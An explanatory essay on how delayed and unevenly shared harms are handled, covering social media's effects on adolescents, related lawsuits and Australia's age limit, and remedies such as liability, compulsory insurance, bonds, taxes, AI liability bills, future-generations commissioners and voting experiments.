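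The evidence therefore supports some harm on average, probably small, but it does not show that social media caused most of the rise in teenage depression. Good experiments on adolescents are only now beginning. Orben and colleagues announced one in January 2026 that will limit social media to an hour a day for some of about 4,000 pupils in Bradford, England. By then Instagram was more than 15 years old and much harder to change than when it was new, because teenagers had made it part of their lives, as Collingridge's dilemma would predict.

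### Who carries most of the risk

An average effect of 0.05 standard deviations could mean that everybody feels very slightly worse. It could also mean that 19 people in 20 are unaffected and the twentieth feels worse by a full standard deviation, which would be a serious harm. The average is the same in both cases, so it cannot show how the risk is distributed.

Some groups seem more vulnerable. Orben and colleagues found in British data that heavier use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later mainly for girls aged 11 to 13 and boys aged 14 and 15, and again for both at 19. In the large deactivation experiment, the gains from leaving Instagram came mostly from women under 25. Luisa Fassi, Orben and colleagues reported in 2025 that British adolescents with a mental health condition spent about 50 minutes more a day on social media than those without one, and compared themselves with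 other people more often. Their condition may be a cause of the extra use, but the extra use also means that those least able to cope with bad experiences online are likely to have more of them.

Sexual approaches from strangers are a more direct danger, and their harm is much less disputed. Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineer, told the US Senate in 2023 about an internal survey in which 13% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted advances in the previous week.

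Some young people lose more than others if they have to leave a social media platform. A gay teenager in a small town may have nobody nearby to talk to. A regulator who considered only the average effect on young people could overlook both the benefit to her and the harm to someone else.

The gap between those who gain and those who bear the risk is widest in countries where platforms employ few moderators who know the language. Haugen's documents showed that in 2020 Facebook devoted 87% of its budget for classifying misinformation to the United States, although only about a tenth of its daily users lived in North America. Facebook said the figure excluded its third-party fact-checkers, most of whom worked outside the United States.

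In Myanmar, Facebook was the main way people used the internet, but in early 2015 the company had only two people reviewing posts in Burmese. Users spread hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and in 2017 the army drove more than 700,000 of them out of the country. The head of a United Nations investigation said social media had played a "determining role". Facebook accepted in 2018 that it had not done enough to stop people using its platform to incite violence. The army and its supporters carried out the violence, and nobody can say how much of it would have happened without Facebook. But many victims had probably never had an account, and the company earned far less in Myanmar than in the countries where it spent most on safety.

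### American courts

US law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so claimants have sued over the platforms' design instead. In the first social media addiction case to reach trial, a young woman known as K.G.M. said she had become addicted as a child. Meta argued that her problems had other causes, and YouTube argued that it was not really social media. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent and awarded $6m. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that a judge refused to overturn the verdict. Both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) and *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

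New Mexico won a larger case. ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026) reports that a jury there imposed a $375m penalty in March, after the state argued that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and hidden what it knew about sexual exploitation. In August the judge ordered Meta to pay another $567m and to limit under-18s to 90 hours a month. That is about three hours a day, which would not affect a typical user. Meta disagrees with the verdict. (The $25bn that Meta must pay under an October verdict, which PBS News' *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever* (2026) describes, was for deceiving Facebook users about privacy.)

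On 26 August Meta settled with most of the other states. PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports that Meta will pay $17bn to end the claims of 47 states and will strengthen its protections for children. Other reports put the sum at $16.68bn or up to $18bn. Florida refused to join because its attorney general thought the terms too weak. The settlement came in the second week of a trial in Oakland, before Zuckerberg was due to testify, so no jury decided whether Meta's designs had harmed children in those states.

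The payment equals about one month of Meta's 2025 revenue. If the company had foreseen it when it bought Instagram in 2012, it would have valued the cost at about $4.5bn, using a 10% annual discount rate. A company that expected years of fast growth from young users could easily have thought that worth paying.

### Australia's age limit

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. Companies that fail to comply face fines of up to A$49.5m, but children and parents face no penalty. The law may offer a way out of the trap that Bursztyn and colleagues describe, because it is meant to make all under-16s leave at once.

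Most Australian children aged 10 to 15 still use social media. *Early days, early insights* (2026), an evaluation by the Australian regulator eSafety, surveyed families before the law took effect and about 1,000 parents and children three months afterwards. The share of children aged 10 to 15 with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. The Next Web's *Most Australian teens are still on social media* reports that the share using social media at all fell less, from 86% to 81%, partly because children can watch many videos without an account. About half of the children who kept an account said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age.

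University of Newcastle researchers obtained similar results from 408 adolescents. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that more than 85% of the under-16s in their study still used restricted platforms and 15% to 19% of adolescents used a fake account. Daily use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose among those over 16. The law may have had a small effect, but with so few participants, the difference could also be due to chance.

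Most children in the eSafety survey reported little or no change in their wellbeing, and 65.4% thought the law had not affected them. Expectations changed more. The share of children who agreed that those without social media are missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%, and fewer parents felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed. If the trap works as Bursztyn and colleagues think, these changes should make it easier for more children to leave. But 74% still believed that most children their age used social media, so a child who obeyed the law was leaving almost alone. The results are therefore little evidence of what would happen if nearly everyone left.

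The survey also found that the share of parents who did not know their child had recently used social media rose from 23.3% to 33.3%. A child who hides her account may be less willing to tell her parents when something goes wrong. Some children also moved to messaging apps and online games. The regulator was evaluating a law it enforces, though Stanford University's Social Media Lab helped design the study and reviewed the report.

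The Australian government said in June that it might strengthen its social media ban for children. *Social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October the government was preparing to sue Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube. In November the country's highest court began hearing two challenges to the law (ABC News, *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*, 2026). A rights group argues that the law denies young people their freedom of political communication, and Reddit also objects on privacy grounds. Britain, France, Spain and several other countries are working on similar laws.

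### Rules on addictive design

The European Union has concentrated on how platforms work. In February 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's design breaks the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. It objected to infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. It also said TikTok's screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss. TikTok rejected the finding as false. If the Commission confirms the finding, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

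Design rules can help adults as well as children, and they leave teenagers free to talk to friends online. But regulators have to distinguish features people enjoy from features that exploit a lack of self-control, which is hard because both increase the time people spend. Allcott and colleagues suggest asking whether users would choose a feature in advance. If most people would turn off autoplay for tomorrow but keep watching when it starts tonight, their viewing time is poor evidence that they want the feature.

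A platform could run that test cheaply by asking users to choose their settings for the following day. Regulators could also require default time limits that users can change. About 42% of participants in the 2020 experiment did not want to change how much they used their phones, and they could turn the limits off. For everyone else, a short wait before a limit can be lifted may be enough, because the temptation often passes. Most phones' built-in tools let people override a limit immediately.

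## Ways to make those who gain answer for later harms

Liability, the rule that whoever causes a harm must pay for it, can in principle narrow both gaps by compensating victims and giving firms that expect to pay a reason to prevent harm. When the harm is delayed, it often does neither. Liability depends on a defendant that is still in business and able to pay, as Meta was when it agreed to pay $17bn in 2026.

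### When the firm cannot pay

Lawyers call someone who cannot pay what a court orders "judgment proof". Shavell (1986) points out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that a person with $30,000 will treat a possible bill of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because $30,000 is all he can lose. Similarly, an electricity company with $100m in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses and spend too little on making it safe.

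The size of the problem depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, whereas under a negligence rule it pays only if it took less care than it should have. Suppose a firm with £250m in assets runs a 10% risk of causing £600m of harm, and could halve that risk by spending £20m. The spending would be worthwhile because it would prevent £30m of expected harm.

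- Under strict liability, the firm's expected bill falls from about £25m to £12.5m. It saves £12.5m by spending £20m, so it does nothing.
- Under negligence, a firm that spends the £20m owes nothing, so it saves the whole £25m and buys the protection.

Shavell shows that a negligence rule generally gives poorer firms a stronger reason to take care, but in this example it stops working once the firm's assets fall below £200m. The victims of a careful firm also receive nothing, and a court may have to decide sixty years later what a careful firm would have done.

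Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos producer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 while still profitable, because it expected more claims than it could pay. A trust took over the claims and soon ran short of money. Since 1995 it has paid victims 10% or less of the agreed value of their claims.

In the running example, the firm could avoid liability without going bankrupt. It could pay its £200m to shareholders by year 20 and close, 40 years before anyone had a claim.

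A firm that expects to survive will still discount the bill heavily. Greenfield and Partnoy suggest that juries add a "kicker" to damages to correct for this. If a decision costs a life worth $10m ten years later, a company that discounts at 7% would have to expect a bill of $17m to $18m before it took as much care as a public that discounts at 1% would want. Over t years, the damages have to be multiplied by

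((1 + firm's rate) / (1 + social rate))^t

If a firm discounts at 12% and society discounts at 3%, the multiplier over 60 years is 152. Damages in the running example would have to be about £91bn, which a company that earned £200m could never pay. The kicker can work for an aircraft maker over ten years, but over 60 years it runs into Shavell's problem.

### When nobody can trace the harm

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish injurers who cannot pay from injurers whom nobody can find. The two problems need different remedies. If courts identify a polluter only half the time, doubling the damages restores its reason to take care, but doubling them has no effect on a firm that already cannot pay.

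Sometimes victims know which product harmed them but not who made it. Judith Sindell blamed her tumour on DES, a drug her mother had taken while pregnant with her to prevent a miscarriage. About 200 companies had sold it. In 1980 California's supreme court allowed Sindell to claim damages from the main manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. This solution requires a known link between the product and the illness, so it would not help the victims of Hansson's chemical C, who never find out that a chemical made them ill.

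### Liability for AI

American lawmakers are considering liability for AI developers. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three serious proposals for regulating advanced AI, none of them yet law. One is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties and place government evaluators inside the companies. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would also make it easier for third parties to sue.

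The European Union withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law after incidents involving AI agents, some of which happened during testing, before the systems were on sale.

Rules like these should work best for moderate harms that can be traced to one model. They would do less to prevent a catastrophe, because no developer could pay for a million deaths. For harms on that scale, the evaluators in the SAFE AI Act probably matter more than its liability clause.

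### Compulsory insurance

Governments can require a firm to buy liability insurance before it starts operating, as most do for drivers. Few firms that couldn't pay for all the harm they might cause would buy enough cover voluntarily. If the man with $30,000 in Shavell's example buys $100,000 of cover, 70% of his premium pays for losses that would otherwise fall on his victims.

Insurance ensures that there is money for victims, but it also affects how careful firms are. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that requiring insurance tends to make firms more careful if insurers can observe their precautions, and less careful if they can't. An insurer can check that a power station has a backup pump and charge a lower premium. But it will struggle to tell how well the station trains its operators, so an insured owner has less reason to train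 them properly.

Delay also makes harms harder to insure. If a policy covers only claims made during the year, this year's premium does not reflect a harm in year 60. If it covers all harm this year's activity ever causes, the victims depend on the insurer surviving that long. Claims on old asbestos policies contributed to the losses that nearly ruined Lloyd's of London around 1990.

Insurers also need many separate risks, so that premiums from policyholders who have no accidents can pay for those who do. This fails when a single accident is enormous. American nuclear operators must therefore buy $500m of cover for each site and contribute to a shared pool if an accident at any site costs more, which raises the total to about $16bn. Because they share the cost, each operator has an interest in how safely the others run their plants. But the law caps the industry's liability at that total,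 while the Japanese government expects the Fukushima disaster to cost well over $100bn.

### Deposits paid in advance

A deposit keeps money available for later harms even if the firm has disappeared. The developer pays the deposit before it starts, and the regulator invests the money and returns it if no harm occurs. To cover £600m in year 60, a deposit growing at 3% a year above inflation would have to be £600m/1.03^60, or about £102m. The developer could instead pay in 20 yearly instalments from its £10m of annual benefits.

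| Yearly return above inflation | Deposit needed now | Or yearly payment for 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | £330m | £18.3m |
| 2% | £183m | £11.2m |
| 3% | £102m | £6.8m |
| 4% | £57m | £4.2m |

At a return of 2% or less, the technology's benefits would not cover the payments. The regulator also has to assume a return in advance. If it collected £102m and the fund earned only 2%, there would be £334m for the million in year 60 instead of £600m.

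A single deposit could stop a project that instalments would allow. A firm that discounts at 12% values its benefits from the technology at £75m, so it would abandon the technology if it had to deposit £102m. A possible refund in year 60 is worth less than £1m to the firm. It would accept instalments, which leave it with £3.2m a year. But if the firm failed after five payments, the fund would grow to only £185m by year 60, although stopping early might also reduce the harm.

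Mining has used this method the longest. Since 1977, American coal companies have had to post a bond before they dig to cover the cost of restoring the land, and regulators release it in stages as the land is restored. How well this works depends heavily on who guarantees the bond and how accurately regulators estimate the cost.

Some states let large coal companies "self-bond", which meant the state accepted a company's own promise to pay. When Alpha, Arch and Peabody went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016, they had more than $2bn of these promises outstanding. Alpha had guaranteed $411m in Wyoming, but the state settled for a priority claim of $61m. The reorganised companies later replaced most of their self-bonds with guarantees from outside insurers, so taxpayers avoided the largest losses. Still, a self-bond is little better than ordinary liability, because it is worth least when the company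 fails and the public needs the money.

The bond for the Summitville gold mine in Colorado was far too small. The owner went bankrupt in 1992, leaving cyanide and acid draining into a river. The state held about $5m, and the cleanup has cost more than $150m. Regulators had set the bond to cover restoring a mine that worked as planned. Cleanup costs would be even harder to estimate for a new technology, because there would be no earlier cleanups to base the estimate on.

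Strict requirements can favour large firms, which borrow more cheaply and can obtain a bond more easily. Shavell warns that such requirements may shut out people who have few assets but whose activities are worthwhile. The economist Judson Boomhower found that after Texas made oil and gas producers provide bonds or similar security in the early 2000s, small firms produced less and caused less environmental damage, and most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records. The firms that shrank were often those that had profited by leaving their costs to others. But in a young industry where a few companies already dominate, a bond could keep out careful newcomers and protect those companies from competition. A regulator could limit this by basing the deposit on how dangerous the product is, so that small firms with safe products pay little.

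### Taxes and shared benefits

Governments collect a tax on a harmful activity at once, so it works even if the firm later fails, and the firm's discount rate hardly matters. If the regulator taxed the technology in the running example by £102m in present value, developers would go ahead only if the benefits were worth more than the harm. The tax narrows the delay between benefit and harm for the decision-maker, but it does not narrow the gap between the people who gain and the people who are harmed unless somebody passes the revenue on, because governments collect it from the thousand who gain and can spend it long before the million who bear the harm are born.

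Two American funds tax an industry's product to compensate people the industry harms. Since 1988 a tax on each dose of most childhood vaccines has paid for the few serious injuries they cause. The rate is now 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents. The fund has paid out about $5bn and holds a surplus of several billion. A tax on coal is supposed to support miners disabled by black lung disease when no employer can pay. That fund has borrowed billions from the Treasury because the tax was too low from the start and coal production has fallen while sick miners still need their benefits. A tax on a declining industry is a poor way to pay for its delayed harms unless the government saves the revenue while the industry is doing well.

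Alaska saves part of its oil income in a fund and pays residents a yearly dividend. The state's constitution forbids politicians to spend the capital, which has remained intact since 1976. The dividend has no such protection, and the governor halved it in 2016 when oil income fell. This suggests a fund for the million would need constitutional or similar protection to last sixty years. But Alaska's fund benefits Alaskans, and most of the people harmed by burning the state's oil live elsewhere.

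The windfall clause, a proposal for AI that Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues set out in 2020, has a similar weakness. Companies would promise in advance to give away a share of any extraordinarily large profits. That would spread the gains of a successful technology, but a company can do great harm without making such profits, and the people it harms may not be the ones who receive the money. To compensate the million people in the running example, a sharing scheme would have to reserve about 68% of the benefits specifically for them.

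### A voice for later people

Money can compensate later people without giving them any influence over the decision. Several countries have tried to represent them.

A 2015 Welsh law requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their actions, and created a Future Generations Commissioner to advise them. The commissioner can review a public body and recommend changes. The body must reply publicly but can reject the recommendations. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a motorway around Newport that would have cost well over £1bn, and the Welsh government cancelled it in 2019. The first minister cited the cost and the environmental damage, so it is unclear how much her opposition affected the decision. That same year, a judge refused to let campaigners use the law to challenge a school closure, finding its duties too vague for a court to enforce. The Auditor General for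 Wales concluded in 2025 that the law had improved some decisions but had not changed the whole system as intended.

Stronger offices have not lasted. Israel's parliament created a commission in 2001 that could delay bills while it examined their effects on later generations, then let it lapse after one five-year term. Hungary gave an ombudsman for future generations considerable powers in 2008 and reduced the office to a deputy's post in 2012.

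Critics object that such guardians are not accountable to voters, and that the people they speak for cannot instruct or dismiss them. A commissioner who thinks future people will want forests and one who thinks they will want wealth can both claim to represent them. This is a strong reason not to give a guardian a veto. It is a much weaker objection to the Welsh model, in which elected ministers still make the decisions and have to explain them, but that also means ministers can ignore the commissioner's advice.

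Courts can require lawmakers to do more about later harms. In March 2021 Germany's constitutional court ruled on a climate law that set targets for cutting emissions up to 2030 but said too little about the years after that. The judges used an estimate that Germany could emit another 6.7bn tonnes of CO2 from 2020 and still do its share to limit warming. The existing targets would have left less than 1bn tonnes for all the years after 2030. Later cuts would have to be so severe that they would restrict almost every freedom, since nearly everything people do involves some emissions. The court held that parliament had to spread the burden more fairly over time.

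The complainants included young people who would live through those cuts, and the court protected their future freedom. It did not give people who are not yet born any rights that others could enforce for them, so the ruling helps them only as far as their interests overlap with those of the living.

Germany's parliament responded to the ruling within months by raising the 2030 target for emissions cuts from 55% to 65% below 1990 levels and moving the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045. In 2024 it weakened the law by dropping the binding yearly limits for individual sectors such as transport. The ruling clearly changed the targets, but nobody can observe what emissions would have been without it.

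UN members adopted the Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024, promising to take future people's interests into account and to review progress in 2028. The declaration is not binding, so a government that ignores it risks embarrassment but no legal penalty.

### What happens when people vote for the next group

Real institutions are hard to test because nobody can rerun a country's history, so *Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) used a game. Groups of five people shared a pool of 100 units worth money, and each person could take up to 20. If the group took 50 or fewer in total, the pool refilled for the next group; otherwise, all later groups received nothing. After each group, there was an 80% chance that another would follow.

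When people decided individually, 68% took no more than their fair share of ten. Yet only four of the 18 pools that continued to a second group had refilled, and none was left by the fourth group. If four people take ten each and the fifth takes 20, the total is 60, which is too much for the pool to refill.

In another version, all five people proposed an amount and each received the median proposal. All 20 pools survived until their games ended. Under this rule, three restrained people can outvote two greedy ones. If 68% of people are restrained, a random group of five has only a 15% chance of being entirely restrained, but an 81% chance of having a restrained majority. Voting also raised the share of people who chose restraint to 88%, probably because they no longer feared that others would take more.

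The vote worked only when it bound everyone. In a third version, three people followed the median of their own votes while the other two took what they liked. Hauser and colleagues used the players' choices to simulate 15 successive groups, and about 84% of pools survived when the vote bound everyone, compared with 1.5% when it bound only three players. They compare the partial vote to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, which did not bind every country.

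Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023) found in *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous* that voting still sustained cooperation when players knew only that the limit lay between 30 and 50 units. That makes the result more relevant to climate change, where nobody knows exactly how much warming is too much. They also mention evidence that electing representatives to decide can reduce cooperation, so a result about direct votes may not apply to parliaments.

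Voting did much worse in a Japanese experiment, *Does Voting Solve the Intergenerational Sustainability Dilemma?* (2020). Groups of three chose between 3,600 yen and 2,700 yen, and taking 3,600 yen reduced what every later group could earn by 900 yen. With one vote each, groups chose the sustainable 2,700 yen only about 9% of the time. Giving one member an extra vote on behalf of later groups raised this to 15%, and giving everyone an extra vote raised it to 17%. Many people used the extra vote for themselves.

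One likely reason for the difference is that greed in Hauser and colleagues' game destroyed everything for everyone who followed, whereas in Japan it only made later groups somewhat poorer. The running example is closer to the Japanese game, since each of the million loses £600 rather than their livelihood. But a majority for forbidding the technology should be easier to win in the example, because most voters are not among the thousand and would give up nothing.

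Discussion may do more than extra votes to protect later groups. In *Negotiating with the future*, Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2016) used the same choice of sums but let each group talk for up to ten minutes. In some groups, one member had to argue for the groups that would follow, although their own payment still came from the present group's money. These groups chose the sustainable option 60% of the time, against 28% for the others. The effect was greatest in groups with few generous members. However, the comparison rests on 60 group decisions by Japanese students, with about £5 or less at stake for each person.

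Outside the laboratory, the results are mixed. In *The impact of imaginary future generations*, Kuo, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked half of about 950 people in Taiwan to imagine living in the future before choosing a climate policy. This increased the probability of choosing a carbon tax by 11%, but nobody in the survey had to pay one. The researchers also report that a similar exercise in Bangladesh influenced rural people but hardly any city dwellers, and that another failed to increase donations to environmental groups. Asking someone to speak for later people is inexpensive and seems worth trying in public meetings, but it cannot replace a rule that binds those who did not attend.

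### The claims of people who are poor now

People in the future will probably be richer on average. The Australian Treasury's *Intergenerational Report 2026* (2026) projects that income per person will be 55% higher by 2065–66. On that projection, someone living on half the average income in Australia today has less than a third of what the average person will have then. It can seem wrong to set money aside for future people while she goes without.

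This objection is strong when the money comes from general taxes that could have paid for her housing or healthcare. It is weaker when the thousand pay for a harm they are causing, because that money was never available for her. The exception is when they pass the cost on in higher prices. And whatever the average, the particular people who will be harmed may be as poor as she is.

Preventing the harm can sometimes help both present and future people. In Kuo and colleagues' survey, the most popular policy was a carbon tax that returned its revenue through lower sales taxes and equal payments to everyone. They projected that the carbon taxes would halve Taiwan's emissions from 2005 levels by 2050, and that this version would raise the incomes of the poorest fifth by 7.5%. Future people would receive none of the revenue, but they would have less climate damage to pay for.
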